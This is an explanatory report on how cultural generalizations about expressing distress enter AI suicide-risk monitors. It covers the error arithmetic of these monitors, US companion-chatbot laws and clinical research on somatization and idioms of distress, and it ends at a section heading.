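# Cultural generalizations in AI risk monitors and the disparities they cause or correct

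## What a risk monitor does and how a cultural generalization gets into it

A risk monitor is a computer system that scores people's writing or health records for signs that someone is in danger. When the score passes a set level, the monitor triggers an action, such as showing a helpline number or alerting a human reviewer. Companies, hospitals and schools use monitors mainly to find people who may be suicidal or in severe distress.

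A cultural generalization here is a claim that members of a group tend to voice distress in a particular way, for example that people from one background talk about their bodies while people from another talk about their mood. The group may share a culture, a race, a language or a neurotype such as autism. An expression pattern is a way of voicing distress that is supposedly more common in one group than in another. A monitor tuned to one pattern will miss people who use another. If it also reacts to the second pattern, it may catch them, but it may also flag people who only have a cold.

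### From input to action

Suppose someone types "my chest is heavy and I cannot sleep" to a chatbot. The monitor first turns this input into features, which are properties it can compute with. An older text monitor counts words from a list, while one that works on health records uses diagnosis codes, prescriptions and past admissions. In a monitor built on a large language model, the features are patterns inside the network that nobody wrote down, and the designer steers the model with instructions in ordinary language. The monitor then combines the features into a score and compares it with a threshold to produce a yes or a no.

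Conversations complicate this, because a person in trouble may write forty messages of which only three are alarming, and someone has to decide how to combine them into one verdict. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, which graded chatbots in simulated conversations with suicidal users. They credited a chatbot with recognizing the risk if it responded in proportion to the danger in at least 60% of the turns where danger was present. If it passed this test but missed even one turn in which the user disclosed a plan, they lowered the grade to "partially recognized". A monitor of users needs a similar rule, and a different percentage could change its verdict on the same conversation.

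The monitor's last step is to act, and the action can be mild or drastic. Under the April 2026 text of AB 1988, a California bill, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a first "credible crisis expression" would bring a warning and a helpline number. A second within 72 hours would suspend the chatbot until a human moderator had read the exchange. (The bill passed one house, but its author called off the Senate committee hearing in June.) A good score doesn't guarantee a good action. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to point users to help.

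### Where monitors run, and what the law requires

Health systems run monitors over patient records and pass the highest-scoring patients to clinicians. The US Veterans Health Administration has done this since 2017. Schools license software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff or, in some districts, the police. Chatbots are the newest and largest setting. Many people now turn to them during a suicidal crisis, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's page *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*. American legislators have responded by making detection compulsory.

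Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, a term that often covers general-purpose assistants. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require operators to have protocols that detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force in September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. There was no federal statute as of 25 October 2026, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on a mental-health app's website.

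California has gone furthest in specifying the required action. Its first law, SB 243, requires operators to refer a user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). People injured by a violation can sue (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). A second law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

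If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, Adam's Law requires the operator to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 helpline, or do both (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The operator can notify a parent only if the notice does not itself put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the law as requiring operators to alert parents, which is stricter than what the legislature passed.

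New York followed in late October with a law for minors that bars 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features, including encouraging self-harm, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. By contrast, Moen reads Illinois's 2025 act as prohibiting therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" at all.

Cultural generalizations matter to California's SB 243 duty because it depends on what the user *expresses*. Someone who writes "I want to kill myself" plainly triggers it. Someone who writes that their chest is heavy may be just as close to suicide and trigger nothing, unless the operator has decided that such words can count. California's crisis provisions also set no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms, for users in general or for any group. Hawaii comes a little closer to a standard by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring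 suicidal ideation, and Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding what happens when a user keeps expressing it, according to Tobey and colleagues. However, Adam's Law lists unlawful discrimination among the harms to children that operators must evaluate before release, which gives them at least one legal reason to examine errors group by group.

### Counting the errors

Three of the standard measures depend on where the threshold sits. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of people not at risk whom it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk. For a reviewer working through a queue of alerts, this is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

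Take a chatbot with 1,000,000 users and assume that 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. Give the monitor a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. But 998,500 users are not at risk, and 1% of them is 9,985. So the monitor flags about 11,335 people, and only 12% of them are in danger. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*:

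positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In this example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases the predictive value only from 12% to 13%, while halving the false positive rate increases it to 21%.

A test of a real filter shows the same collapse. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a filter from Verily, the health technology company that employs most of the researchers and paid for the work. The filter is a large language model with detailed clinical instructions. It first decides whether a message shows any mental health crisis, from suicide and self-harm to abuse and psychosis, and then which kind.

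On 1,800 synthetic messages, half of them crises, its sensitivity was 99.0% and its specificity 99.2%. On 794 mental-health-related messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, sensitivity was still 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. Nelson and colleagues then projected the predictive value for message streams in which crises are rarer than in their evenly split tests.

| Share of messages that show a crisis | Predictive value, synthetic messages | Predictive value, NVIDIA messages |
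|---|---|---|
| About 50% (as tested) | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 86.7% | 26.8% |
| 2% | 71.6% | 12.4% |
| 1% | 55.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 38.3% | 3.4% |

At the 0.15% of the worked example, the same error rates would give roughly 16% and 1%. The 38.3% in the better column is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 20% to 57%, because the filter made only seven false positives on the synthetic set. The non-crisis messages in that set were things like billing queries and appointment logistics, which are easy to tell from crisis messages, so the NVIDIA column is probably the better guide to a chatbot where people regularly talk about their feelings.

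A monitor can have a high predictive value and still miss most crises. OpenAI's general moderation model missed 523 of the 900 crises in the synthetic messages. Its projected predictive value at 2% prevalence was still 89.5%, well above the Verily filter's, because it hardly ever raised a false alarm.

These figures are per message, whereas those in the worked example are per person, and the difference is large. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, and the errors are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

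The other two measures describe the scores before anyone picks a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen at-risk case scores higher than a randomly chosen case not at risk. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches what happens. If a monitor is well calibrated, about two in a hundred of the people it puts at 2% will have the outcome. Both measures can miss a gap between groups unless someone checks for one. If every member of one group scores four points lower than an equally distressed member of another, the ranking within each group is unchanged, so the two AUCs are identical. But a common threshold misses far more people in the lower-scoring group. Calibration can also be perfect overall while the monitor overstates risk in one group and understates it in the other.

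"Equal errors" is also ambiguous. If at-risk people make up 0.30% of one group and 0.15% of another, a monitor with the same sensitivity (90%) and false positive rate (1%) in both will have a positive predictive value of 21% in the first and 12% in the second. Anyone who claims that a monitor is fair to both groups has to specify which measure is equal.

These numbers also depend on labels, which record someone's decision about who was truly at risk. The two clinicians who labelled the Verily messages agreed almost perfectly, but 91% of the crisis messages were explicit statements of risk. Agreement is harder to reach when the signs are subtle. When Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve their definitions of five risk levels, only "Early Signs" fell short, with four of the six accepting it. If labellers don't recognize "heavy chest" as an expression of distress, a monitor that ignores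 the phrase is credited with a correct negative, and its measured sensitivity stays high while it misses people. The Verily study could not have detected this problem because its messages were all in English and were synthetic, so they had no authors whose group could be recorded.

### Four routes for a generalization

To see how a belief about a group gets into this machinery, suppose that a monitor flags a message at 10 points, and that "my chest is heavy and I cannot sleep" earns 6 from anyone: 2 for the chest and 4 for the sleeplessness. A designer believes that depressed members of group A often describe depression as a weight on the chest. (Both the points and the group are invented.)

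The most direct route is a group variable in the model. The monitor receives the user's group as one more feature, and this can do two quite different jobs. In a simple additive model, the score might be

score = *a* + *b*·(bodily complaint) + *c*·(group A) + *d*·(bodily complaint × group A)

The term *c* raises or lowers the score of every message from group A, even a question about pharmacy opening hours. It represents a belief about how common suicide risk is in the group, not how its members express themselves. The term *d* applies only when a member of group A mentions the body, so it represents the expression pattern. With *c* at zero and *d* at 5 points, the sentence scores 11 and is flagged when a member of group A writes it, but scores 6 when anyone else does. People who argue about "adding race to the model" often don't specify which term they mean.

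A designer can instead give each group its own threshold or its own model. Lowering the threshold for group A to 6 points would flag the sentence, but it would also flag every other message from group A that scores between 6 and 9, whether or not it mentions the body. A separate model for group A is more precise in principle, since it can learn a different weight for every feature, but it has much less data to train on. If group A makes up a tenth of the million users, and the same 0.15% of its members are at risk, the model has 150 at-risk people to train on instead of 1,500.

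Both of these use group-specific features, which are features whose weight, meaning or threshold depends on the group to which the monitor assigns the person. A phrase list applied to everyone does not. If the designer adds "heavy chest" to the list at 5 extra points, the sentence scores 11 whoever writes it. The generalization is still the reason the phrase is on the list, and the effects are still uneven. If members of group A do use the phrase more, they will receive more of the flags, both correct and mistaken. People outside the group will receive some too, for example when they have bronchitis and have slept badly.

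Under Adam's Law, operators face a similar choice about age rather than culture. They must either determine each user's age or give all users the protections for children.

The last route is through the training text, and a generalization can enter this way even if no designer believes it. A language model learns word associations from that text, which may link a heavy chest to heart disease far more often than to despair. If so, the sentence scores 3 and the user is advised to see a doctor. The model may also score the sentence differently when the surrounding messages are in a certain dialect, mention a mosque, or include a name common in group A. It then behaves as if it had a group variable, though no one added one and no one can look up its weight. An evaluator can test for this by changing only the cue and comparing the scores.

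In practice the routes overlap. A filter like Verily's runs on written instructions, and one added sentence could tell it that people from group A often describe depression as chest pressure. That sentence amounts to a group variable written in prose, but without the words "from group A" it is an entry on a phrase list. AB 1988 would have required detection by "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", which would have pushed operators away from lists that a critic can inspect and toward associations that can be found only by testing.

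Given the right numbers, we can calculate whether a cultural generalization narrows or widens the gap in errors between groups. Suppose that, among the same 100,000 members of group A, 150 of them at risk, the monitor catches only 60% of at-risk people, compared with 90% elsewhere, and that its false positive rate is 1% everywhere. It misses 60 people in group A, when it would have missed 15 at 90% sensitivity. If the group-specific rule about chests raises sensitivity in group A to 90% but also raises the false positive rate there to 3%, the gap in missed cases closes and a gap in false alarms opens. Group A now gets about 3,000 false alarms instead of about 1,000, or some 44 more for each additional person found. That may be acceptable if a flag brings up a helpline number, but it may well not be if a flag sends a police officer to the door.

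Giving the extra points to everyone would shrink the new gap but raise the total number of false alarms. If the false positive rate among the other 900,000 users rose from 1% to 1.5%, group A's rate would be 1.5 percentage points higher than theirs instead of 2, and the monitor would raise about 4,500 more false alarms outside the group.

All of that assumes that the designer was right about group A. If depressed people in the group don't talk about their chests, then even with the rule the monitor misses the same 60 people, and the group still gets the 2,000 extra false alarms.

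## Somatization: do some cultures express depression through the body?

A designer who has a risk monitor add points when members of one group mention a heavy chest is acting on a belief about how that group expresses depression. Since the 1970s, psychiatrists have debated whether depressed Chinese people talk about their bodies while depressed Westerners talk about their mood and thoughts. They call the emphasis on the body somatization and the emphasis on mood and thoughts psychologization. The claim is so well known that researchers have tested whether language models reproduce it. If it is right, a monitor that searches for "I feel hopeless" will miss depressed Chinese users who write about headaches. The clinical evidence supports a narrower claim, mostly about what patients tell a doctor first.

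"Somatization" has several meanings. Doctors use it for a family of disorders in which bodily symptoms are themselves the illness, and for one aspect of hypochondria. Even when it describes how depressed people present themselves, it has three meanings, which Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) distinguish in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*.

In the mildest sense, somatization means putting bodily complaints first when seeking help. A depressed man tells the doctor about his headaches because he expects headaches to get him treatment, or because he is ashamed of feeling sad, but he will talk about his mood if the doctor asks. The word can also mean that depression makes aches and palpitations feel more intense, so he has more of them to report. In the strongest sense, he reports only bodily symptoms and denies any distress, even when asked directly.

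These meanings have different consequences for a monitor. If people merely mention the body first, a chatbot that asks one follow-up question, or a monitor that reads a few more messages, will probably find the distress. If they deny distress, words about the body may be the only signal. If depression heightens bodily sensation in everyone, those words carry some information about users of every background.

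### Neurasthenia in Hunan

Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, started much of the modern debate with a study of 100 outpatients at a medical college in Changsha, China. Their doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, or weakness of the nerves, a diagnosis that covers fatigue, poor sleep, aches and dizziness. Kleinman reinterviewed them using American diagnostic criteria and concluded that 87 had some form of depression. Yet 90% complained of headaches, 78% of insomnia and 73% of dizziness, and only 9% of depressed mood.

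A designer needs to know what share of depressed people complain of headaches, and how that compares with another group. Kleinman's 87% is instead the share of neurasthenia patients who were depressed, and his study had no comparison group. He also started with people whose diagnosis rested largely on bodily complaints, which partly explains the high rate of headaches. Some of the pain may not have been an expression of depression, since Kleinman found previously undiagnosed chronic pain syndromes in 44 of the patients. The patients also revealed their depression when he questioned them carefully, which fits better with mentioning bodily symptoms first than with denying depression.

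Patients in Hunan had good reasons to emphasize physical symptoms. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, notes that Kleinman worked there in 1980 and 1983, when the damage of the Cultural Revolution was still fresh. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group*, a review by Parker, Gladstone and Chee (2001), reports that Maoists treated depression as a sign of wrong political thinking during the Cultural Revolution, and it was safer to complain of a headache. Neurasthenia also carried little of the stigma of mental illness, and it fitted the traditional Chinese view that illness comes from an imbalance of vital energy. Both patients and doctors preferred the label. In one week, doctors at a Hunan clinic diagnosed neurasthenia in 30% of patients and depression in 1%.

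Parker, Gladstone and Chee concluded that Chinese people tend to deny depression or express it through the body, but they expected Western influence to have changed this sharply since the early 1980s. They also pointed out that re-diagnosis can go both ways, since a Chinese psychiatrist could examine Americans with major depression and diagnose many of them with neurasthenia.

The choice of label can greatly affect the statistics. In 1993, psychiatrists and psychologists surveyed 19,223 people in seven regions of China and found only 16 who had ever had a mood disorder, or 0.08%. A more recent survey, cited in *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion* (Yik and Chen, 2023), put the lifetime rate of major depression in China at 3.4%, about forty times higher. The two surveys used different definitions, and depression may have become more common, but neither seems likely to account for most of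 the gap. A monitor trained on Chinese clinical records from the 1980s would have learned to treat headaches and insomnia as evidence against depression, because the doctors who wrote them gave that combination a different label.

### What patients mention first

Parker, Cheah and Roy (2001), in *Do the Chinese somatize depression?*, compared 50 depressed Chinese outpatients in Malaysia with 50 depressed white outpatients in Australia. The two groups were similar in age and sex ratio. The researchers wanted to find a set of bodily symptoms that would help doctors detect depression in Chinese patients, which is also what the designer of a group-specific feature wants.

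When asked which symptom had brought them to the psychiatric service, 60% of the Malaysian patients who answered (28 people) named a bodily one, compared with 13% of the Australians (6 people). The contrast looked very different when the patients went through a list of 39 symptoms and marked how often they had had each one in the past week. Psychiatrists in Singapore had helped write the list by nominating the bodily complaints they saw most often in depressed Chinese patients.

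| Symptom present in the past week | Malaysian Chinese | Australian |
|---|---|---|
| Chest heaviness | 64% | 63% |
| Body aches and pains | 64% | 64% |
| Insomnia | 84% | 86% |
| Chest pain | 62% | 33% |
| Depressed mood | 70% | 98% |
| Feeling helpless or hopeless | 36% | 94% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 84% | 54% |

Chest heaviness, which was on the Singapore psychiatrists' list, was as common among the Australians as among the Chinese, and so were insomnia and general aches. Chest pain and trouble breathing did differ, but Parker and colleagues could not put together a set of bodily symptoms that stood in for depression in the Chinese group. They suspected that depression heightens bodily sensation in people of any culture. The two groups differed most in psychological symptoms, above all hopelessness.

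The Malaysian patients reported far less hopelessness than the Australians but more suicidal thoughts, which should worry anyone who builds a monitor around hopelessness. However, only 40% of the Malaysians reported "thoughts of death", which is hard to reconcile with 84% having suicidal thoughts. Some had answered in Malay or Chinese, and the researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English but did not test whether the concepts had the same meaning. The two groups also came from different settings, with some of the Malaysians coming from primary care clinics, while all the Australians were patients of one psychiatrist.

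A much larger study by Gregory Simon and colleagues tested all three meanings of somatization. It used data that the World Health Organization collected in 1991 and 1992 from 15 primary care centres in 14 countries, where 1,146 patients met the criteria for major depression. Of these, 69% gave only bodily symptoms as their reason for coming, with the share ranging from 45% in Paris to 95% in Turkey. Part of this variation was associated with the type of clinic. Where most patients had no regular doctor, the odds that a patient reported only bodily symptoms were 1.8 times as high (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7).

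Somatization in the other two senses did not vary significantly between centres, so those senses describe cultural differences less well. About half of the depressed patients had several unexplained bodily symptoms, a rough measure of heightened sensation, and 11% denied psychological symptoms when an interviewer asked directly.

The result on denial is weaker than it looks. With about 76 depressed patients per centre, an 11% rate means about eight deniers at each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between centres. And people who deny both low mood and loss of interest cannot meet the standard criteria for major depression, so the study would have left them out. The study does establish that most depressed patients seeing an ordinary doctor first report physical symptoms, and that nearly half of those in Paris do.

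### Who asks, and how

Like the clinic, the interviewer and the form of the question may affect what patients report. Andrew Ryder and colleagues examined this in 2002 with 175 Han Chinese outpatients in Changsha, at the hospital where Kleinman had worked, and 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto. Each patient first explained in their own words why they had come, then answered a clinician's structured questions. Each also filled in a questionnaire privately.

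The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms than the Canadians in both the open-ended and structured parts of the interview. In the open-ended part, most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for demographics. On the questionnaire, there was no difference. Dere and colleagues summarize that the Chinese patients clearly emphasized bodily symptoms only when a clinician they did not know asked them structured questions. By contrast, the Canadians reported more psychological symptoms on all three measures.

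The same two groups of patients also described what they tend to focus on when anxious, and the pattern reversed, with the Canadians reporting more attention to the body than the Chinese. A rule that Chinese users express distress through the body would therefore get the direction of the difference wrong for anxiety, at least by these patients' own account. Yik and Chen describe another study in which Chinese students who sought counselling put forward bodily complaints in China but not in the United States.

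### Equal distress, different answers

Raw comparisons like these leave a problem unsolved. If one group reports more headaches, its members may be more depressed, or they may be more willing to report headaches at the same level of depression. Only the latter is an expression pattern. Psychologists call it differential item functioning: two people with equal underlying distress but from different groups have different chances of endorsing the same item. An item is free of it if, at every level of distress,

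P(item | distress, group) = P(item | distress)

Once we know how distressed someone is, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict how they will answer. For example, two invented groups each contain 100 depressed people, most with severe depression in one group and most with mild depression in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly depressed members | 20 | 80 |
| Severely depressed members | 80 | 20 |
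| Agree "I am tired": mild, severe | 30%, 80% | 30%, 80% |
| Agree "I am tired": whole group | 70% | 40% |
| Agree "I feel hopeless": mild, severe | 10%, 50% | 30%, 70% |
| Agree "I feel hopeless": whole group | 42% | 38% |

Group A reports tiredness much more often only because more of its members are severely depressed. At the same severity, members of both groups are equally likely to report it. The two groups agree with the hopelessness item at almost the same rate overall, but at either level of severity, members of group A are 20 percentage points less likely to agree with it. A designer who compared only the totals would add an unnecessary group-specific rule for tiredness and overlook hopelessness, the one item that needs attention.

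Parker and colleagues tested for this with a Rasch model, which gives each symptom a location *b*, the level of depression at which a person has an even chance of reporting it:

P(yes | depression θ, group *g*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b_g*))

A symptom counted as a "yes" only if the patient had it most or all of the time. For chest pain, the location was −0.39 in the Malaysian group and 3.2 in the Australian group. At θ = 0, the middle of the scale, the formula gives a 60% chance that a Malaysian patient reports chest pain and a 4% chance that an Australian does. With only 50 patients in each group, the exact percentages mean little, and the comparison assumes that the middle of the scale is the same level of depression in both groups. But the direction of the difference fits the designer's theory. It also shows that chest pain and chest heaviness can give quite different results, even though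 a designer might well put them on the same phrase list.

Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance when equally distressed people get equal scores, whichever group they belong to. The 39-symptom questionnaire may well have lacked it. The Malaysian patients averaged 38.9 out of a possible 117 and the Australians 54.2, even though psychiatrists had rated the Malaysians as more severely depressed. The ratings may be wrong instead, because different psychiatrists rated the patients in each country, without shared criteria. If the ratings are right, a single cut-off on this questionnaire would miss more of the Malaysian patients, just as a monitor with a common threshold misses more people from a group that scores lower at the same level of risk.

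### Symptom by symptom

Dere and colleagues reanalysed the data from the Changsha and Toronto patients to find out which symptoms produced the overall contrast. Because they used the same data, their results refine Ryder's study but do not replicate it. For each symptom in the structured interview, they compared the two groups after adjusting for the patient's total score on symptoms of that type. Whenever a symptom still differed between the groups, they removed it from the total and repeated the calculation.

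This method finds symptoms that depart from a group's general pattern, so it finds nothing if one group over-reports every bodily symptom by the same amount. That is roughly what happened with the typical bodily symptoms of depression, such as fatigue, insomnia, dizziness and weight loss. The Chinese patients reported more of nearly all of them, pain being the exception, and no single symptom accounted for the difference.

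Two psychological symptoms were unexpectedly high in the Chinese group, depressed mood by 0.42 standard deviations and what the researchers labelled "suppressed emotions" by 0.55. Despite that label, the question asked whether patients had stopped reacting emotionally to events that would normally affect them. Hopelessness was unexpectedly high among the Canadians, by 0.38. Dere and colleagues call all three effects large, but 0.5 is conventionally medium. The hopelessness result also stopped being significant once they removed "suppressed emotions" from the total. The symptoms patients volunteered before any structured questions are more persuasive evidence.

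| Symptom | Changsha | Toronto | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Volunteered among the first four problems* | | | |
| Depressed mood | 56.0% | 48.6% | No |
| Fatigue | 21.1% | 28.0% | No |
| Pain | 9.7% | 9.4% | No |
| "Suppressed emotions" | 5.1% | 0.9% | No |
| Hopelessness | 1.1% | 8.4% | Yes |
| *Reported in the structured interview* | | | |
| Weight gain | 1.7% | 15.9% | Yes |
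| Increased appetite | 1.1% | 11.2% | Yes |
| Sleeping too much | 5.7% | 17.8% | Yes |
| Agitation | 22.3% | 18.7% | No |

More than half of the Chinese patients brought up depressed mood without prompting. A rough confidence interval puts their rate between about 5 percentage points below the Canadian rate and 19 points above it, so it is unlikely that these patients avoid talking about sadness. Several bodily symptoms were more common in Toronto. Researchers had usually excluded the bodily symptoms on which Westerners score higher (weight gain, increased appetite and oversleeping) from their scales, because these are the opposites of the typical symptoms and a patient can't gain and lose weight at once.

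Findings on oversleeping also differ between Chinese populations. It was rarer in Changsha than in the Western comparison group, but far more common in Malaysia, at 82% against 36%. The studies used different questions about it, but a designer who read only the Changsha study would give oversleeping the opposite weight from one who read only the Malaysian study. Parker, Gladstone and Chee had warned against treating well over a billion people, spread over many countries and dozens of ethnic groups, as one population.

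The contrast with Kleinman's figures is just as large. In the same institution, the share of patients who complained of depressed mood went from 9% to 56% in about two decades. The comparison isn't like for like, since all of Kleinman's patients had a neurasthenia diagnosis and the later ones needed only a core symptom of depression or neurasthenia. Still, by 2002 the clinic's doctors rarely used the old diagnosis, and Dere and colleagues think that patients had learned a new script for describing their suffering. The old one has not vanished: Hall, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the association between depression and shenjing shuairuo*, a survey of adults in Guangzhou, describe traditional concepts of mental illness as still prevalent in China. (*Shenjing shuairuo* is the Chinese term for neurasthenia.)

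These patients had already come to a psychiatric clinic in a big city. People who see a general practitioner about their stomach, or who live in a village far from any psychiatrist, may well say less about their mood.

### Is Western psychologization the odd pattern?

Calling a bodily presentation "somatization" implies that depression is really a matter of mood and thoughts, which some people then translate into bodily terms. Ryder and others have asked instead why Westerners say so much about their thoughts. Their main evidence is that the groups differ more, and more consistently, in psychological symptoms than in bodily ones. Parker and colleagues found the same pattern when they condensed their list into a bodily score and a cognitive score. The Malaysian and Australian groups were three times as far apart on the cognitive score (1.29) as on the bodily score (0.42).

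Dere and colleagues add that elaborate thinking about distress, as in hopelessness, distinguishes the Canadians, while plain sadness is common to both groups. This distinction doesn't hold in Malaysia, where patients reported much less sadness and depressed mood than the Australians, as well as less hopelessness.

A comparison of two countries can't show which one is unusual. Simon's data are more useful because they cover 14 countries, and most patients in them presented with only bodily symptoms. In primary care, then, patients who first mention their mood are the exception. The studies of psychiatric outpatients can't settle the question for people in general, because many Western patients reach a psychiatrist only after another doctor has called their problem depression. The Toronto clinic, for example, encouraged family doctors to check for depression before referring anyone.

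A monitor's list of phrases such as "hopeless" and "worthless" can create an unintended disparity even though it applies to everyone. In Parker's samples, hopelessness or helplessness was present in 94% of depressed Australians and 36% of depressed Malaysian Chinese, so a monitor that relied on those phrases would be much less sensitive to depression among the Malaysian Chinese. Giving extra weight to reports of a heavy chest would do little to close that gap, because the two groups reported this symptom equally often.

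### From the consulting room to the text box

People who type to a chatbot are not facing an unfamiliar doctor. The closest evidence for their situation comes from Yik and Chen, who asked 152 students at a Hong Kong university to recall a recent illness and anonymously list up to ten words describing it, in Chinese. Seventy of the students had grown up in mainland China and 82 in Hong Kong. The mainland students identified more strongly with Chinese culture, so Yik and Chen expected them to use more bodily words and fewer emotional ones.

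Emotion words made up a larger share of the mainland students' answers (49%) than of the Hong Kong students' (38%). Bodily words made up 18% of the mainland students' answers and 23% of the Hong Kong students', a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups used more emotion words than bodily ones, even though the topic was illness.

The students' responses were written and anonymous, like typed messages, but they were lists, and they described an illness rather than depression. The correlation between Chinese identity and emotion words was also weak, at 0.23. Some of the difference may come from the students' circumstances rather than their culture. "Lonely" was a common word in the mainland group, and many of these students had presumably fallen ill far from their families.

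Between 14% and 19% of the words fitted neither category. *Nanshou*, for instance, can mean suffering in body or in mind depending on the context, so the researchers created a "somatic–emotion" group for such words. The Hong Kong students used more of them. A monitor that counts bodily and emotional words separately has to put *nanshou* in one list or the other, and that choice may create a cultural difference.

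An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Jeanne Tsai and colleagues had Chinese Americans and European Americans talk in English about their relationships and childhoods (reviewed in Ma-Kellams, 2014, *Cross-cultural differences in somatic awareness and interoceptive accuracy*). The Chinese Americans used more bodily words, and those less acculturated to American culture used the most. Since everyone spoke English, a difference between languages can't explain the result. Yik and Chen note that the European Americans did not use more emotion words than the acculturated Chinese Americans, but that comparison doesn't show whether the less acculturated group talked less about feelings.

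People who talk more about their bodies do not necessarily sense them better. Ma-Kellams describes four experiments in which East Asians judged changes in their bodies, such as their heart rate, less accurately than European Americans did. In another study, West Africans reported being more sensitive to their bodies than European Americans did, but they judged their heart rate less accurately. If some groups mention the body more, the reason may be habits of attention and speech rather than stronger sensations.

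A bodily phrase is evidence of depression to the extent that depressed people use it more than other people do, so the correct weighting can be the opposite of the designer's rule. Suppose that 64% of depressed people in both groups mention a heavy chest, as in Parker's samples, and that 16% of non-depressed people in group B mention one but 32% in group A, because people in group A talk about their bodies more in general. (The figures for non-depressed people are invented.) The phrase is then four times as common among depressed people as among non-depressed people in group B, but only twice as common in group A, so it should earn fewer points when a member of group A writes it. A group's tendency to talk about the body more justifies extra points only if it is true of the group's depressed members in particular.

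The comparisons by Parker, Ryder and Dere included only patients who were already in treatment or seeking it. A designer can use them to estimate how often depressed people in each group report a symptom, which bears on sensitivity, but can't use them to estimate a false positive rate. They also measure depression, whereas most monitors are meant to detect suicide risk.

Operators may find the effect of the setting easier to use than that of culture, because they know whether someone is typing into a symptom checker or a companion app but usually don't know the person's culture. Using a symptom checker is like answering a doctor's questions, so users of any background may well report physical symptoms first, as most of Simon's patients did. The same people may write about their feelings in a companion app. Operators could test this on their own products by giving users in both settings a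 private questionnaire about their mood, checking whether its items work the same way in each group, and comparing the answers with what the users had typed.

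## Idioms of distress: when a phrase signals suffering but not a disorder

People often express suffering in stock phrases, which anthropologists call idioms of distress, instead of naming symptoms. A woman in Zimbabwe may say that she is thinking too much, and a young man in Dhaka may say that he has "tension". People use the best-studied idioms for everything from a bad evening to a suicidal crisis, which creates a difficulty for designers who read about them in the clinical literature and want to add them to a risk monitor.

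The American anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idioms of distress" in 1981, after fieldwork in South India. His 2010 essay *Idioms of Distress Revisited* defines them as "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress in local worlds". The distress they express ranges from mild stress to suffering so severe that people can no longer function. Idioms can be behaviors as well as phrases, such as smoking more or asking for medical tests. Nichter also counts familiar terms like "depression" and "PTSD" when people use them loosely about themselves, so it is also difficult for a monitor to tell whether "I'm so depressed" in English signals a disorder.

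### Idiom, symptom, cause or syndrome

"Thinking too much" can be a symptom, a causal explanation, a syndrome or an idiom of distress. It is a symptom when depressed patients in Uganda list "too many thoughts" among their complaints, and a causal explanation when someone blames it for high blood pressure. Some speakers of Haitian Creole describe it as a syndrome, an illness in its own right with poor sleep, weight loss and a habit of sitting with the chin on the palm. People use the phrase as an idiom to let others know that something is wrong, whether or not the speaker is ill.

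These examples come from *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015), a review of 138 publications on the phrase and its equivalents. About 35% of the publications treated it mainly as a symptom, 28% as a syndrome and 20% as a cause, while 13% mixed these uses. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that these categories come more from researchers than from the people who use the phrase. They find "syndrome" the most misleading label because the phrase's meaning varies so much, even within one culture.

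Psychiatrists used to call an illness found in only one culture a "culture-bound syndrome". Such a syndrome can serve as an idiom of distress, but it doesn't always. Nichter's example is vaginal discharge in South India. Some women complain of it to express stress, but others hide it because their neighbours associate it with infidelity. A monitor could pick up only the women who complain.

The DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, uses the broader term "cultural concepts of distress" for the ways groups experience, understand and communicate suffering. *Still Standing Inside* (Claudius, Shino and colleagues, 2022) explains that idioms are one type. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Concepts of Distress*, the term "culture-bound" had become hard to defend because many supposedly unique conditions overlap with conditions that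 go by other names elsewhere.

### The category fallacy

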